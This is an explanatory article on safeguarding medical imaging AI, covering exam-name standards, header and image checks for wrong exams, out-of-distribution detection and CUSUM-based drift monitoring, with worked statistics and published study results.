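Routing rules would be easier to maintain if every hospital used the same exam names. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) used RadLex, its dictionary of radiology terms, to create names for nearly 1,000 common procedures. These names form the LOINC/RSNA Radiology Playbook (LOINC is a coding system for medical tests and observations). Each name combines elements such as the modality and body part.

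In an example from Microsoft's *Radiology procedure inference*, the software matches the local exam name "Foot Complete Min 3 Views, (RT)." to LOINC code 48476-6, "XR FOOT - RIGHT GE 3 VIEWS", where "GE" means "at least". A rule can then look for one code instead of dozens of local spellings. But the code describes the whole exam, so it does not identify which image is the side view. The code for the order also stays the same if the technologist X-rays the wrong foot.

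Hospital systems also need a common way to request an AI analysis. When an exam ends, the hospital information system typically sends a short message in a format called HL7. *Bringing AI to the clinic* describes a hospital platform that waits for this message and then queries PACS, the image archive, for details of how the scanner made the images, because the message doesn't include them.

In 2020, IHE (Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise), an organisation that develops common methods for connecting medical software, published a fuller procedure called the AI Workflow for Imaging profile. One system creates a request that specifies the type of analysis and links to the images. The request can also include the patient's age, the body region, the contrast agent and the reason for the exam. A task manager assigns the request to an AI program, which claims the task, fetches the images, stores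 the result and marks the task complete. Other systems can receive notifications at each step, so staff can find requests that were never completed.

The profile makes the supplier of the AI program responsible for documenting which inputs it supports, preferably in a form that other software can read. According to the profile, knowing that images are available is not enough to decide which analysis to run. The hospital still has to set its own rules for that decision. The profile also has no method for confirming that the body region in a request is correct.

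The standard is still developing, and SIIM's *AI Workflow for Imaging Technical Framework Supplement* lists it as a version for trial implementation. In a presentation on IHE's AI work, Kammerer (2025) said that systems still need a way to exchange information about which exams and series an analysis requires. Until they have one, engineers must copy a model's requirements into the routing rules by hand and remember to change the rules when the supplier updates the model.

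### Correcting labels automatically

Software can also rewrite inconsistent labels before the gate reads them. Tariq and colleagues tested a commercial program that does this, and its results on head CT show how well the approach could work for the imaginary bleed detector.

The program gave the correct body part for 270 of 290 labelled head series (93%). Tariq and colleagues found that its body-part errors on CT occurred especially where anatomical regions overlap. A gate that relied on the new labels might therefore reject some valid head scans.

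The program also mislabelled the contrast status of seven of 265 series made without dye, all from one exam. The gate would reject these too, so their results would be missing but not misleading. Labelling a scan with dye as one without it would be more dangerous. The program did not do this in any of the 32 head series with dye, but these came from only five exams, too few to show that the error is rare.

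Other programs learn to identify a series from many header fields. For MRI, these fields can include physical settings such as echo time, which help identify the type of scan even if its name is vague. *Revisiting Integration of Image and Metadata for DICOM Series Classification* (2026) presents a method that combines the header with the images and can use an incomplete header without filling in the missing values. On liver MRI, the method outperformed those that used only the header or only the images.

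A hospital that corrects labels automatically should keep the original values. If the original and corrected body-part labels differ, staff may be able to trace the error to a faulty preset. Overwriting the field erases that evidence, and a wrong correction then looks the same as a correct label.

### Limits of the gate

Adding rules blocks more unsuitable exams but also more valid ones. The bleed detector has nine checks. If each wrongly stopped 1% of valid exams, independently of the others, together they would stop about 9%. In a hospital with 200 valid head scans a week, about 17 patients a week would not have their scans analysed by the model or would have to wait for someone to approve them.

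A blank contrast field is normal for a scan without dye, but it can also mean that nobody recorded the dye. If the gate treats every blank as "no contrast", it will pass some scans with dye, but if it treats every blank as unknown, a technologist will have to check almost every head scan. The example uses the description to decide, which helps only if the description is right. Some missing fields are ambiguous by definition. CT headers can record whether the scanner corrected for metal implants, but under the DICOM standard, a missing field means that it may or may not have done so.

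Comparing an exam's header with its image can expose a false label, at least when the mismatch is large. Cross-checks between records cannot do this if every record repeats the label. *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability* (2026) trained a model to match MRI scans with their metadata, then tested it on new scans with deliberately corrupted metadata. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model's detection score was 0.981 for severe errors in fields such as the scan type and 0.976 for large errors in numerical units. Subtle errors were harder to detect.

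## Can software tell from the image itself that the exam is the wrong kind?

Software can often recognise a wrong exam from its pixels, even when every label on it is false. One method is to train a classifier to recognise a property such as body part, view, contrast phase or MRI sequence, and compare its output with the header. This can reveal, for example, that an X-ray labelled "frontal" is a side view. Another method is out-of-distribution detection, which measures how much an image differs from those used to build a model and flags it if the difference is too large. This can show only that the image is unusual, but it does not require a list of possible mistakes.

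Both methods are much better at catching gross errors, such as a CT slice sent to a chest X-ray model, than subtle ones. When wrong exams are rare, many of the alarms are false.

### Classifiers for X-rays

*Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification* (Mitsuyama, Takita and colleagues, 2025) describes two networks, one that sorts X-rays into seven body-part categories and another that identifies the view and rotation of chest X-rays. The body-part network was trained on 237,475 X-rays from one institution and correctly classified 98.5% of 91,490 X-rays from another. The view network was also right on 98.5% of images from an institution that had not supplied its training data. Most of its errors confused the two frontal views, and it separated side views from frontal ones with 99.8% accuracy.

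The headers were less reliable. Two radiologists had to change the body-part category taken from the header for 3.9% of X-rays at the first institution and 12.8% at the second. Some of these changes may reflect the study's categories, which counted the lower spine as abdomen, for example. Even so, a network that is wrong on 1.5% of images is a useful check on such headers. The team has published web tools that flag an image for human review when its label and the network's answer differ.

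The view network sometimes mistook a back-to-front X-ray for a front-to-back one when the heart was large, and for a side view when the spine was badly curved. A gate based on this network would therefore tend to hold back exams from these patients more often than others. The study left out children, so its results do not show whether the networks would work on them.

A classifier can assign an image only to a type on its list. Dratsch and colleagues trained a network to recognize 30 types of X-ray, which made up 81.7% of those taken at their hospital in 2017. It would have labelled each of the remaining 18.3% as one of those 30 types.

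The network's confidence offers some protection, because its average probability was 95.2% for correct answers and 68.2% for wrong ones. Dratsch and colleagues suggest sending an image straight to a diagnostic model if it falls in a reliable category and the probability is above 90%. A person would check images in less reliable categories with a probability below 70%. But the averages come from images of the 30 types, so they do not show how confident the network would be about a type it had never seen.

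On X-rays from other institutions, the network correctly identified 89.8% of 1,114 frontal chest images and almost never labelled other images as frontal chest X-rays. Used to screen images for a chest model, it would have blocked nearly all the wrong images but also about 114 valid ones.

### The AIX-COVNET pipeline

Selby and colleagues combined several image checks in AutoQC, the AIX-COVNET collaboration's quality-control software for chest X-rays. They designed it to clean up research collections before developers train a model, but a hospital could use similar checks on live exams. They used 21,862 X-rays, one per patient, from five collections. They developed the software on two collections, one from Britain and one from the Valencia region of Spain, and kept the other three for testing. A trainee radiologist labelled the images under an experienced colleague's supervision.

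AutoQC has four stages, each of which standardises the image for the next and marks unsuitable X-rays for review or exclusion. According to the trade article *Enhancing Chest Radiograph Quality Control with Automation*, the software first evens out differences in contrast between manufacturers, then corrects images stored as negatives and removes printed text. Other tools correct rotation, crop the borders, identify the view and score the image's quality.

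Removing the text matters because a network can learn to recognise a view from letters printed in the corner. If a technologist had used the wrong marker, the network would then repeat the mistake. Selby and colleagues found that a network trained on the original X-rays became significantly less accurate at identifying the frontal projection when the text was removed. Networks trained on images without text did well whether the software had filled in the text area or covered it with a black box.

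The text-removal tool cleared all the markings from 88.5% of test images, and another 8.9% had none. It left some markings on 2.3% and failed completely on 0.4%. In 0.47% of images, it painted over part of the lungs after mistaking jewellery or metal on clothing for text. A hospital should therefore run this kind of check on a copy and send the untouched image to the diagnostic model.

The quality score had a specificity of 96.7% but caught only 34.0% of poor images. Most of the images it missed had scratches or missing pixels, which were especially common in one test collection. When the researchers excluded images with these faults, sensitivity rose to 100%, but that figure applies only to the faults the tool can recognise, which are blurring, low contrast, excessive sharpness and large blank borders.

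The whole pipeline took about 17 seconds per image on a system with 100 CPUs and one GPU. At that rate, 10,000 X-rays processed one at a time would take about 47 hours. The delay for a single patient is short, but that is a lot of hardware for a check that runs before the diagnostic model. A hospital that wanted to confirm only the body part and view would not need all the stages.

### MRI scans and contrast dye

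Both people and software recognise body part more easily than contrast dye. *A large dataset of brain imaging linked to health systems data* reports that in 3.3% of cases annotators could not tell whether a series showed a brain, and in 14.7% they could not tell whether dye was present.

Kujawa and colleagues built a program with five modules to identify MRI series from children with a type of nerve-tissue tumour. Four modules use only the header. The fifth uses the central slice of a T1-weighted scan to detect whether the patient had received dye, and it was the least accurate, at 84.1% compared with 95.8% to 99.4% for the others. About 77% of the T1-weighted scans had dye, so labelling every scan that way would have been almost as accurate. The team used the image for the hardest question, so these figures do not show that headers are better than images in general. A single slice may also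 contain few of the vessels and tissues that dye brightens.

The program also has a category called "others" for positioning images, calculated maps, screenshots and rare types of scan. A routing system would particularly need to stop these, but the full program put only 44% of 260 such series in the right category and gave the rest the names of ordinary scans. The module responsible was 95.8% accurate when tested alone, but only 7% of series belonged in the category, so a module that never rejected anything would have been 93% accurate. This module uses the header, but an image classifier would face a similar difficulty, because a screenshot and a positioning image have little in common.

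### When the checker is out of its depth

A classifier that checks images can itself fail on images unlike those in its training data. Macfadyen, Duraiswamy and Harris-Birtill combined 102 datasets totalling 4.5 million images and trained networks to distinguish CT, MRI, PET and X-ray (*Classification of hyper-scale multimodal imaging datasets*, 2023). The best network was 96% accurate on datasets it had not seen, but it recognised only 28% of the bone X-rays in one dataset and 62% in another. The researchers attribute this to a lack of variety in the training data, since most of the X-ray datasets showed only chests.

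Mitsuyama and colleagues' body-part network correctly classified 98.6% of images from the collection on which the other network scored 28%. The two networks had different tasks, but Mitsuyama's had been trained on more than 57,000 limb X-rays. A hospital therefore needs to test a checker on every kind of exam it might receive, including those that should never reach the diagnostic model.

Some newer models, such as the one in *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations*, do not need a fixed list of exam types. A hospital could also ask a general-purpose model that accepts images and text whether an X-ray shows the chest from the front, but the inconsistent decisions reported in *Same Evidence, Different Verdicts* are a reason for caution.

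### Measuring how unfamiliar an image is

An out-of-distribution detector first converts an image into a feature vector, a list of numbers that a network calculates from patterns in the pixels. A real vector can contain hundreds of numbers, but suppose there are only two, so each image is a point on a graph. Among the training images, each feature has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, and the two usually rise and fall together (a correlation of 0.8).

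Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point in the same direction, regardless of their length:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching features, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the vectors. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For an image with features (6, 2) and a training average of (4, 4), the result is (6 × 4 + 2 × 4) / (√40 × √32), or about 0.89.

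Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image is from the training average, allowing for the usual spread of the features and the links between them:

D = √[(x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)]

In this formula, x is the image's feature vector, μ is the training average, and S is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. With two features, the formula becomes:

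D = √[(u² − 2ruv + v²) / (1 − r²)]

Here u and v are the number of standard deviations each feature is above its average (negative if below), and r is the correlation between the two features. For the image at (6, 2), u is 2 and v is −2, so D = √[(4 + 6.4 + 4) / 0.36], or about 6.3.

| Image | Features | Straight-line distance from average | Cosine similarity | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
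| A | (6, 6) | 2.8 | 1.00 | 2.1 |
| B | (6, 2) | 2.8 | 0.89 | 6.3 |
| C | (12, 12) | 11.3 | 1.00 | 8.4 |

Images A and B are the same straight-line distance from the average. But A follows the usual pattern, in which both features are high together, and B doesn't, so they differ in both cosine similarity and Mahalanobis distance. Image C has extreme values in the usual proportions, so its cosine similarity is perfect and it looks unusual only by Mahalanobis distance.

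The detector also needs a limit beyond which it flags an image. A common choice is to score every training image and flag any new image whose score is more than three standard deviations from the training average. In this example, if the features follow a normal distribution, the limits are a cosine similarity of about 0.98 and a Mahalanobis distance of about 3.2. Cosine similarity would flag only B, and Mahalanobis distance would flag B and C.

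### Tests on CT slices and chest X-rays

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (2024), Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues tested both measures on single images, then simulated 60 days of monitoring with cosine similarity alone. In the CT test, the valid images were axial slices of the abdomen, and the wrong ones were coronal or sagittal slices. All the images were only 28 × 28 pixels.

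With cosine similarity and a network trained to place similar slices close together, the detector caught 98.0% of the wrong slices and passed 84.8% of the valid ones. The network was trained on labelled examples of both kinds, so the test shows only how well the detector catches a mistake its developers expected.

The team also tried an autoencoder, a network that learns without labels by compressing images and then reconstructing them. It caught only 1.4% of the non-axial slices with cosine similarity and 0.3% with Mahalanobis distance. The researchers attribute this to its features, which placed valid and wrong slices at similar distances from the training average. It raised very few false alarms, with specificities of 98.9% and 99.9%, but only because it flagged almost nothing.

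For chest X-rays, the researchers trained a network to separate healthy from abnormal images, using 112,120 frontal X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. They gave it no examples of the wrong kind of image. When tested on CT, MRI, ultrasound and bone X-ray images, the detector caught 98.4% of them, with a specificity of 99.1%. Simple measures such as average brightness and texture were not enough to separate these images from chest X-rays. An autoencoder caught 91.2%, much better than it did in the CT task, so a method's success on one task is a poor guide to its success on another.

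Detecting children's chest X-rays was harder. The detector flagged 85.4% of them and correctly passed 85.1% of the adult X-rays.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a hospital checks 10,000 CT slices, of which 1% are in the wrong plane. With the sensitivity of 0.980 and specificity of 0.848 that Zamzmi and colleagues reported in their preprint, the detector catches 98 of the 100 wrong slices. It also flags 15.2% of the 9,900 valid slices, or about 1,505. Only 98 of the 1,603 alarms, about 6%, are correct.

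The text of the journal version repeats these two figures, but its table gives 0.985 and 0.884, which would mean that about 8% of alarms are real. The 0.884 may be a copying error, because the table also lists it as the upper end of that figure's confidence interval.

The outcome depends heavily on specificity, as the same calculation for the other tests shows:

| Wrong images, 1% of 10,000 | Wrong images caught | Valid images flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
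|---|---|---|---|
| Non-axial CT slices | 98 | 1,505 | 6% |
| Other images among chest X-rays | 98 | 89 | 52% |
| Children among adult chest X-rays | 85 | 1,475 | 5% |

If each alarm took a person one minute to check, the CT detector's alarms would take about 27 hours and those from the detector for non-chest images about three hours. When errors are rarer, a smaller share of alarms are real. If only one image in 1,000 were not a chest X-ray, about 10% of the non-chest detector's alarms would be real.

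A detector with lower sensitivity can therefore be more useful. Zamzmi and colleagues compared their method with one-class classification, in which a network learns to place all valid images inside a small sphere and flags those that fall outside. On CT, one-class classification had a sensitivity of 0.872 and a specificity of 0.924. In the example, it would miss 11 more wrong slices than their method but raise half as many false alarms.

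In the CT test, a limit of three standard deviations flagged 15% of valid images. It would have flagged only about 0.3% if the scores had followed a normal distribution. A hospital therefore needs to measure the false-alarm rate on its own valid exams.

Judging a whole series at once would help. In a series of 40 slices, the CT detector would flag about six on average if the series is axial and 39 if it is coronal. A rule that rejects a series only when more than half of its slices are flagged could separate axial from coronal series, provided the false alarms do not cluster in a few patients. Zamzmi and colleagues could not test this because their dataset did not record which slices came from the same patient. For this error, checking the orientation field in the header is usually simpler.

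A classifier built to detect one known mistake can also produce fewer false alarms. If 1% of 10,000 X-rays labelled frontal were really side views, and the view network of Mitsuyama and colleagues misclassified about 0.2% of each kind, it would catch nearly all 100 side views and wrongly flag about 20 frontal ones. Roughly five in six alarms would be correct.

### An unfamiliar image is not always misread

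Zamzmi and colleagues also tested their detector on adult chest X-rays from a hospital in Spain, and it flagged 85.2% of them. They presented this as success in detecting a subtle difference between collections, but they did not test whether a diagnostic model misread the flagged images. If the model worked well at that hospital, using the detector to reject images would withhold a useful result from most patients there.

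The Spanish result also makes the test on children harder to interpret. The children's X-rays came from a different collection than the adult training images, and the detector flagged them at almost the same rate as the Spanish X-rays. It may have responded partly to the equipment or image processing, not just to the patients' age. Zamzmi and colleagues warn that the method does not identify the cause of a difference. A fairer test would use adults and children imaged on the same machines.

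Specificity was 99.1% in the test with non-chest images, 85.1% in the test with children's X-rays and 82.6% in the Spanish test. Specificity depends only on the valid images, so one detector with fixed limits should pass about the same share of adult American X-rays in all three tests. The limits, the network or the sample of valid images must therefore have differed, and a hospital should not expect a single detector to match the best figure from each test.

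A diagnostic model can also misread images that resemble its training data. A small lung nodule changes only a few pixels of a chest X-ray and may hardly affect its feature vector. The detector would then pass the image whether the diagnostic model found the nodule or missed it. An older child's chest X-ray can look much like an adult's but still require a different standard for heart size.

The choice of features can also hide a relevant difference. A network trained to separate healthy from abnormal chests may discard anything that does not help with that task, such as an unusual exposure setting. Two images can then have almost the same feature vector even though a network trained for a different diagnosis would score them very differently. Using features from the diagnostic model itself may reduce this mismatch, but the detector will still miss any differences that the model discards.

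## How can drift be detected before anyone knows the true diagnoses?

A stream of exams can change even when no single image looks unusual. For example, a new X-ray detector might make every chest image slightly sharper, yet each image could still pass an out-of-distribution check. Comparing recent exams with those from a period when the model worked well requires no diagnoses, and in tests it has revealed large changes within days or weeks. But detecting a change does not show whether the model has become less accurate.

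### Comparing recent exams with a baseline

The hospital chooses a baseline period for which staff have checked the model's accuracy. It then reduces each day's exams to a few numbers, such as the share that the model flags, the patients' average age or the images' average distance from the training images. If a number moves too far from its baseline value, a program raises an alarm. Guan and colleagues call this data monitoring when it uses the model's inputs and unsupervised model monitoring when it uses the outputs.

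A two-sample test compares whole distributions instead of averages. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of values below each possible cutoff in two sets and finds the largest gap. If 60% of the baseline scores were below 0.2 but only 45% of this month's are, the gap at that cutoff is 0.15. A chi-square test compares counts for categories such as sex or view, and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares many image features at once. To judge whether a difference could be due to chance, a program can pool the two sets of exams, then split them at random and recalculate the difference hundreds of times. The p-value is roughly the share of random splits that give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

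*An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to monitor a model for chest X-rays. The p-value was 0.41 without drift, and below 0.001 when the images suddenly came from another manufacturer's machines or when the patients' age suddenly changed.

A p-value depends on the number of exams as well as the size of the change. Suppose the share of men rises from 50% to 52%. With 500 exams in each set, the p-value is about 0.53, so the change looks like chance. With 10,000 in each set, it is about 0.005. A busy hospital could therefore get alarms about trivial changes, and a small hospital could miss important ones.

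### The three-sigma chart and CUSUM

Control charts track a number from day to day. According to *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, a well-designed chart keeps false alarms below a chosen rate and detects important changes as quickly as possible.

A three-sigma chart raises an alarm when the day's value, x, is more than three standard deviations (σ) from the baseline mean, μ:

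alarm if x < μ − 3σ or x > μ + 3σ

This chart treats each day separately, so it ignores a long run of slightly high values. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the deviations instead. It keeps one sum for upward shifts (U) and another for downward shifts (L), both starting at 0:

U = max(0, previous U + x − μ − k)

L = max(0, previous L + μ − x − k)

Either sum triggers an alarm when it exceeds the limit h. The allowance k is a small amount subtracted every day so that ordinary variation does not build up. Common choices are k = 0.5σ and h = 4σ.

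Suppose a hospital group runs a model on about 900 exams a day. The model flags 10% of them on average, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point between days. A scanner update then raises the average to 11%. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, the first nine days might look like this:

| Day after the update | Exams flagged | Upward sum U |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.3% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 10.4% | 0.7 |
| 3 | 11.7% | 1.9 |
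| 4 | 10.7% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 11.6% | 3.2 |
| 6 | 10.1% | 2.8 |
| 7 | 11.2% | 3.5 |
| 8 | 10.8% | 3.8 |
| 9 | 11.4% | 4.7 |

CUSUM raises an alarm on day 9. The three-sigma chart raises none because no day is above 13% or below 7%. After this update, each day has only about a 2.3% chance of exceeding 13%, so the chart takes about 44 days on average to raise one.

The advantage depends on the size of the shift. These are the average waiting times in days, assuming that the daily values follow a normal distribution and do not depend on one another:

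| Lasting shift | Three-sigma chart | CUSUM, h = 4 | CUSUM, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 168 | 465 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 27 | 38 |
| 1σ | 44 | 8 | 10 |
| 2σ | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 3σ | 2 | 2 | 3 |

With h = 4, CUSUM gives about twice as many false alarms as the three-sigma chart. With h = 5, it gives fewer false alarms than the three-sigma chart and still detects a shift of 1σ in about 10 days. The three-sigma chart detects a very large shift just as fast as CUSUM.

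Hospital data often break the assumptions behind these figures. For example, weekend exams may come mostly from the emergency department and differ consistently from weekday exams. A hospital could avoid alarms every Saturday by keeping separate baselines for weekdays and weekends.

### False alarms and delays in breast screening

Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models*, tested CUSUM on mammograms from Emory University. The researchers, several of them from the FDA, used a cancer-detection model that had won an international competition. They simulated 60 days of 100 exams each, then another 60 days in which a filter removed noise from the images. None of the 12,800 patients had cancer, so the team could calculate the model's specificity each day.

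The filter raised average specificity from 0.837 to 0.876, a shift of about 1.6 standard deviations. Over 1,000 repetitions, the results depended on the settings, given here in standard deviations:

| Allowance k | Limit h | Average delay | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.1 days | 285 days |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4.1 days | 990 days |
| 1 | 4 | 7.1 days | 14,979 days |
| 1 | 5 | 8.9 days | No false alarms |

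The 285 days is longer than the theoretical 168, so a hospital should measure the false-alarm rate on its own data instead of relying on a formula. The change was an improvement, at least in specificity, but CUSUM still raised the alarm because it responds to shifts in either direction.

Small shifts take much longer to detect. In another simulation, average performance fell from 0.86 to 0.83, with a daily standard deviation of 0.05. CUSUM took about 27 days to detect this drop with k = 0.6 and h = 4. With k = 1, it took 184 days. The allowance, k, was then larger than the shift, so the sum could grow only by chance.

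CUSUM works on any daily number, so it can monitor one that, unlike specificity, does not require ground truth. *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026) monitored the test negativity rate, the share of exams that the model calls negative. When performance shifted by 1.5 standard deviations, CUSUM detected the change within five days on average, with about 293 days between false alarms. Prathapan and colleagues expect almost no false alarms in 60 days with an average of 40 exams a day and suitable settings. They also found that a chart tuned to small shifts can work when daily values do not follow a normal distribution.

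Because very few women in screening have cancer, the negativity rate closely follows specificity and changes little with sensitivity. If eight in 1,000 women have cancer and the model's sensitivity falls from 90% to 50%, the negativity rate rises by only about 0.3 percentage points. A chart of the rate would be unlikely to reveal the fall in sensitivity soon, unless its cause also changed the scores of healthy women.

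CUSUM also needs an initial period in which the model works normally, to estimate the baseline mean. A small error in that estimate accumulates day after day. If the estimate is wrong by a quarter of a standard deviation, the average time between false alarms falls from 168 days to about 74 (with k = 0.5 and h = 4). The problem is larger if the model works badly from the start. In Aberdeen, a chart based on Mia's own early results would have used its excessive recall rate as the baseline.

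Prathapan has also presented AIM-CU, a statistical tool for choosing CUSUM settings. Staff enter the false-alarm rate they can accept, and the tool calculates suitable settings and the expected delay in detecting a shift of a given size.

### A rising share of wrong images

CUSUM can also monitor how unfamiliar the images are. Zamzmi and colleagues applied it to the similarity scores from their out-of-distribution detector, averaged over each day's images. They simulated 60 days of 100 images each. During the first 30 days, between 0% and 1% of the images were of the wrong kind. In the CT simulation, the share then rose to between 3% and 5%.

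The three-sigma chart raised one alarm in the second month of the CT simulation (day 37 in the preprint, day 34 in the journal article). After that, the daily averages stayed within the chart's limits. CUSUM raised an alarm two days after the change.

For chest X-rays, the share of wrong images rose to between 3% and 5% according to the preprint's abstract, but to between 2% and 4% according to its body. The journal article gives the lower range in its body and omits the figures from its abstract. With k = 0.5, the preprint gives a delay of one day in its text and two in its table, while the journal article reports no delay. CUSUM was fast in every version, but these differences make it hard to say exactly how small a change it detected.

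In the preprint, raising k from 0.10 to 0.75 increased the detection delay from two days to four for CT and from one day to two for chest X-rays. There were no false alarms at any setting, but 30 days is too short to measure a low false-alarm rate. A chart that gives a false alarm every 168 days on average has about an 84% chance of giving none in 30 days.

The third simulation added children's chest X-rays to a stream of adult ones, again raising their share to between 3% and 5%. CUSUM detected the change within a day, but it also raised false alarms before the change. Zamzmi and colleagues suggest that some older children's X-rays looked very similar to adults'.

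The comparison may have been unfair to the three-sigma chart. Zamzmi and colleagues write that its limits came from the spread of individual images, even when the chart tracked daily averages. An average of 100 independent images varies only about a tenth as much as a single image, so these limits would be too wide for daily averages. They add that an alert triggered when two of three consecutive days fell beyond two standard deviations might have caught the change.

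### Combining headers, images and scores

An alarm based on one number can miss a change in another. *CheXstray* (Soin, Merkow and colleagues, 2022) combines header fields, image features from an autoencoder and the model's scores into a single measure. The header fields include age, sex, view, manufacturer and exposure settings.

CheXstray compares the latest 30 days with the baseline and repeats the comparison every day. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for numbers and the chi-square test for categories. The team found the p-values too noisy, so they used the sizes of the differences instead. Each difference then goes through three steps:

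1. Subtract its usual value and divide by its usual variation, so that all the differences are on the same scale.
2. Multiply it by a weight, which is larger if the difference tended to accompany poor model performance in earlier data.
3. Add the results to get one concordance score, which falls as the new exams become less like the baseline.

Soin and colleagues tested this on Spanish chest X-rays from 2014, using those from 2013 as the baseline. They imitated a failed routing rule by letting side views reach a model built for frontal views. The model's AUC fell from above 0.9 to about 0.85, and the concordance score fell from a baseline average of 0 to about −4. When they sent only side views, the AUC fell to about 0.75 and the score to about −8.

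These side views had correct labels, so the header fields helped reveal them. If they had been mislabelled as frontal, CheXstray would have had to rely on the images and the model's scores.

Another test came closer to that situation because the images had no metadata. The team added three children's X-rays for every X-ray in the original stream. The concordance score dropped sharply, while the AUC for pneumonia fell less. Soin and colleagues think an alarm is appropriate even if performance doesn't fall, because such models are not usually authorised for use in children.

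In a third experiment, they replaced the normal exams with exams the model found difficult. The weighted score fell further as the exams became harder, but an unweighted version hardly separated the easier streams from the harder ones. This evidence for weighting is weaker than it seems, because the team had chosen the weights using difficult exams selected in a similar way, and changes in a real hospital may not resemble those exams.

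### COVID-19 in Ontario

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested drift detection on a real event, the arrival of COVID-19 in March 2020. They used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a hospital group in Ontario, Canada. The pandemic changed these images because many more patients had hazy patches in both lungs and fewer people came to hospital with other diseases.

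The team compared three detectors, all based on MMD:

- The image detector used 512 features from an autoencoder.
- The output detector used the scores that a diagnostic model gave for 14 findings.
- The combined detector used both the image features and the scores.

The pandemic test used 500 images from each of two 30-day periods, set 30 days apart, and moved both periods forward in time. The combined detector signalled the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, although with a delay. The model's AUC, averaged over the findings, barely changed, so anyone monitoring only this average would have missed a change that was obvious to radiologists.

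Kore and colleagues then created artificial shifts by adding patients from one group to samples of 4,000 images. The combined detector was usually the most sensitive, and the output detector was nearly as good. But sensitivity varied greatly between groups. The combined detector registered a shift when patients aged 18 to 35 made up an extra 5% of the sample, whereas inpatients or patients over 65 had to make up an extra 30%. The team could not explain the difference. A monitor that works well for one group may therefore give little warning about another.

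Detection also depended on sample size. When the team added men to the sample, the combined detector needed 4,000 images and a 40% increase in men before the p-value fell below 0.05. With 500 images, it never fell below 0.1. The detector could pick up the pandemic with 500 images because the pandemic changed the images much more. A large imaging provider might collect 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one could need months, and by then many patients would have had results from a model that was no longer reliable.

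Testing more often also produces more false alarms. At a p-value threshold of 0.05, about one test in 20 raises a false alarm when nothing has changed. If the tests are independent, that is about one false alarm every 20 months with monthly tests, or one every 20 days with daily tests. Kore and colleagues did not correct their p-values for repeated testing.

The model may have been affected even though its AUC stayed stable. In the artificial shifts, average performance measures changed by less than 3%, but results for individual findings changed more. Software had also extracted the "true" diagnoses from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that drift can affect labels produced this way.

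Drift can also make an accuracy check misleading even when the diagnoses are right. In an example adapted from earlier work, a hospital checks 90 alerts for men and 10 for women each month. It finds that seven of the men's alerts and two of the women's are false, or 9% overall. If women come to make up 90% of patients with alerts but the hospital keeps checking the same mix, it will still find 9%, while the real figure will be about 19%. A drift alarm would show staff that the sample needs to change.

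### MMC+ in Boston

Researchers from Microsoft and Massachusetts General Hospital developed a successor to CheXstray called MMC+. Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, tested it on 90,581 chest X-ray exams from July 2019 to June 2021. Like CheXstray, MMC+ combines headers, images and model scores, but the combined value rises with drift instead of falling. A general-purpose medical image model supplies the image features, so a hospital does not have to train an autoencoder on its own scans. MMC+ also shows an uncertainty range, which widens when there are few exams.

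The baseline was October to December 2019, and the team set the alarm limit at 10 using a method that did not require examples of drift. MMC+ stayed steady until mid-March 2020, then rose quickly and remained high until the end of the study. If drift began on 10 March, when Massachusetts declared a state of emergency, MMC+ raised no false alarms but missed the drift in the first 27 of the 479 daily checks that followed. Each check covered 30 days of exams, so the early ones included mostly exams from before the drift.

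When the researchers instead counted drift as starting 30 days after the declaration, MMC+ missed no windows and raised three early alarms. Neighbouring windows share 29 of their 30 days, so these results are less precise than they appear. In effect, the test contains one large event, so it gives little idea of how MMC+ would respond to a modest scanner update.

Unlike Kore and colleagues, the Boston team saw clear changes in accuracy, because they looked at each finding separately. They counted how often the AUC stayed within three standard deviations of its baseline average:

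| Finding | MMC+ below 10 | MMC+ at 10 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 71% | 5% |
| Lung opacity | 83% | 10% |
| Pneumonia | 91% | 51% |
| Fluid in the lungs (oedema) | 85% | 81% |
| Pneumothorax | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy could change even when MMC+ was low, as the figure of 71% for an enlarged heart shows. MMC+ could also be high without the model getting worse, as during the pandemic, when the model's AUC for lung opacity rose.

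The header fields helped to explain why the model's performance on enlarged hearts fell. The share of X-rays taken from front to back rose over the same period, from under 20% to over 40% by mid-2020. This view makes the heart look larger. Staff using image features alone would have known that the images had changed, but not that the view was a likely reason.

Merkow and colleagues also applied an MMD test like the one used in Ontario to their own data. The p-value often crossed the alarm limit when no substantial change had occurred. They argue that a monitor should measure the size of a change, because p-values can make trivial changes look important when there are many exams. This measure still needs an alarm limit, which they advise each hospital to set for itself.

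When a change is permanent, the hospital can choose a new baseline. After the team did this in January 2021, MMC+ returned to its normal range. Staff need to check the model's accuracy first, or they may use a period of poor performance as the baseline.

### Separate charts for smaller groups

A chart for the whole hospital can hide a problem in one department. In Boston, MMC+ rose sharply and stayed high in the emergency department. In an operating room at an outpatient centre, the range of uncertainty widened as the number of exams fell. After 50 days with no data, the readings returned to normal. The combined chart would not have shown this difference between the two departments.

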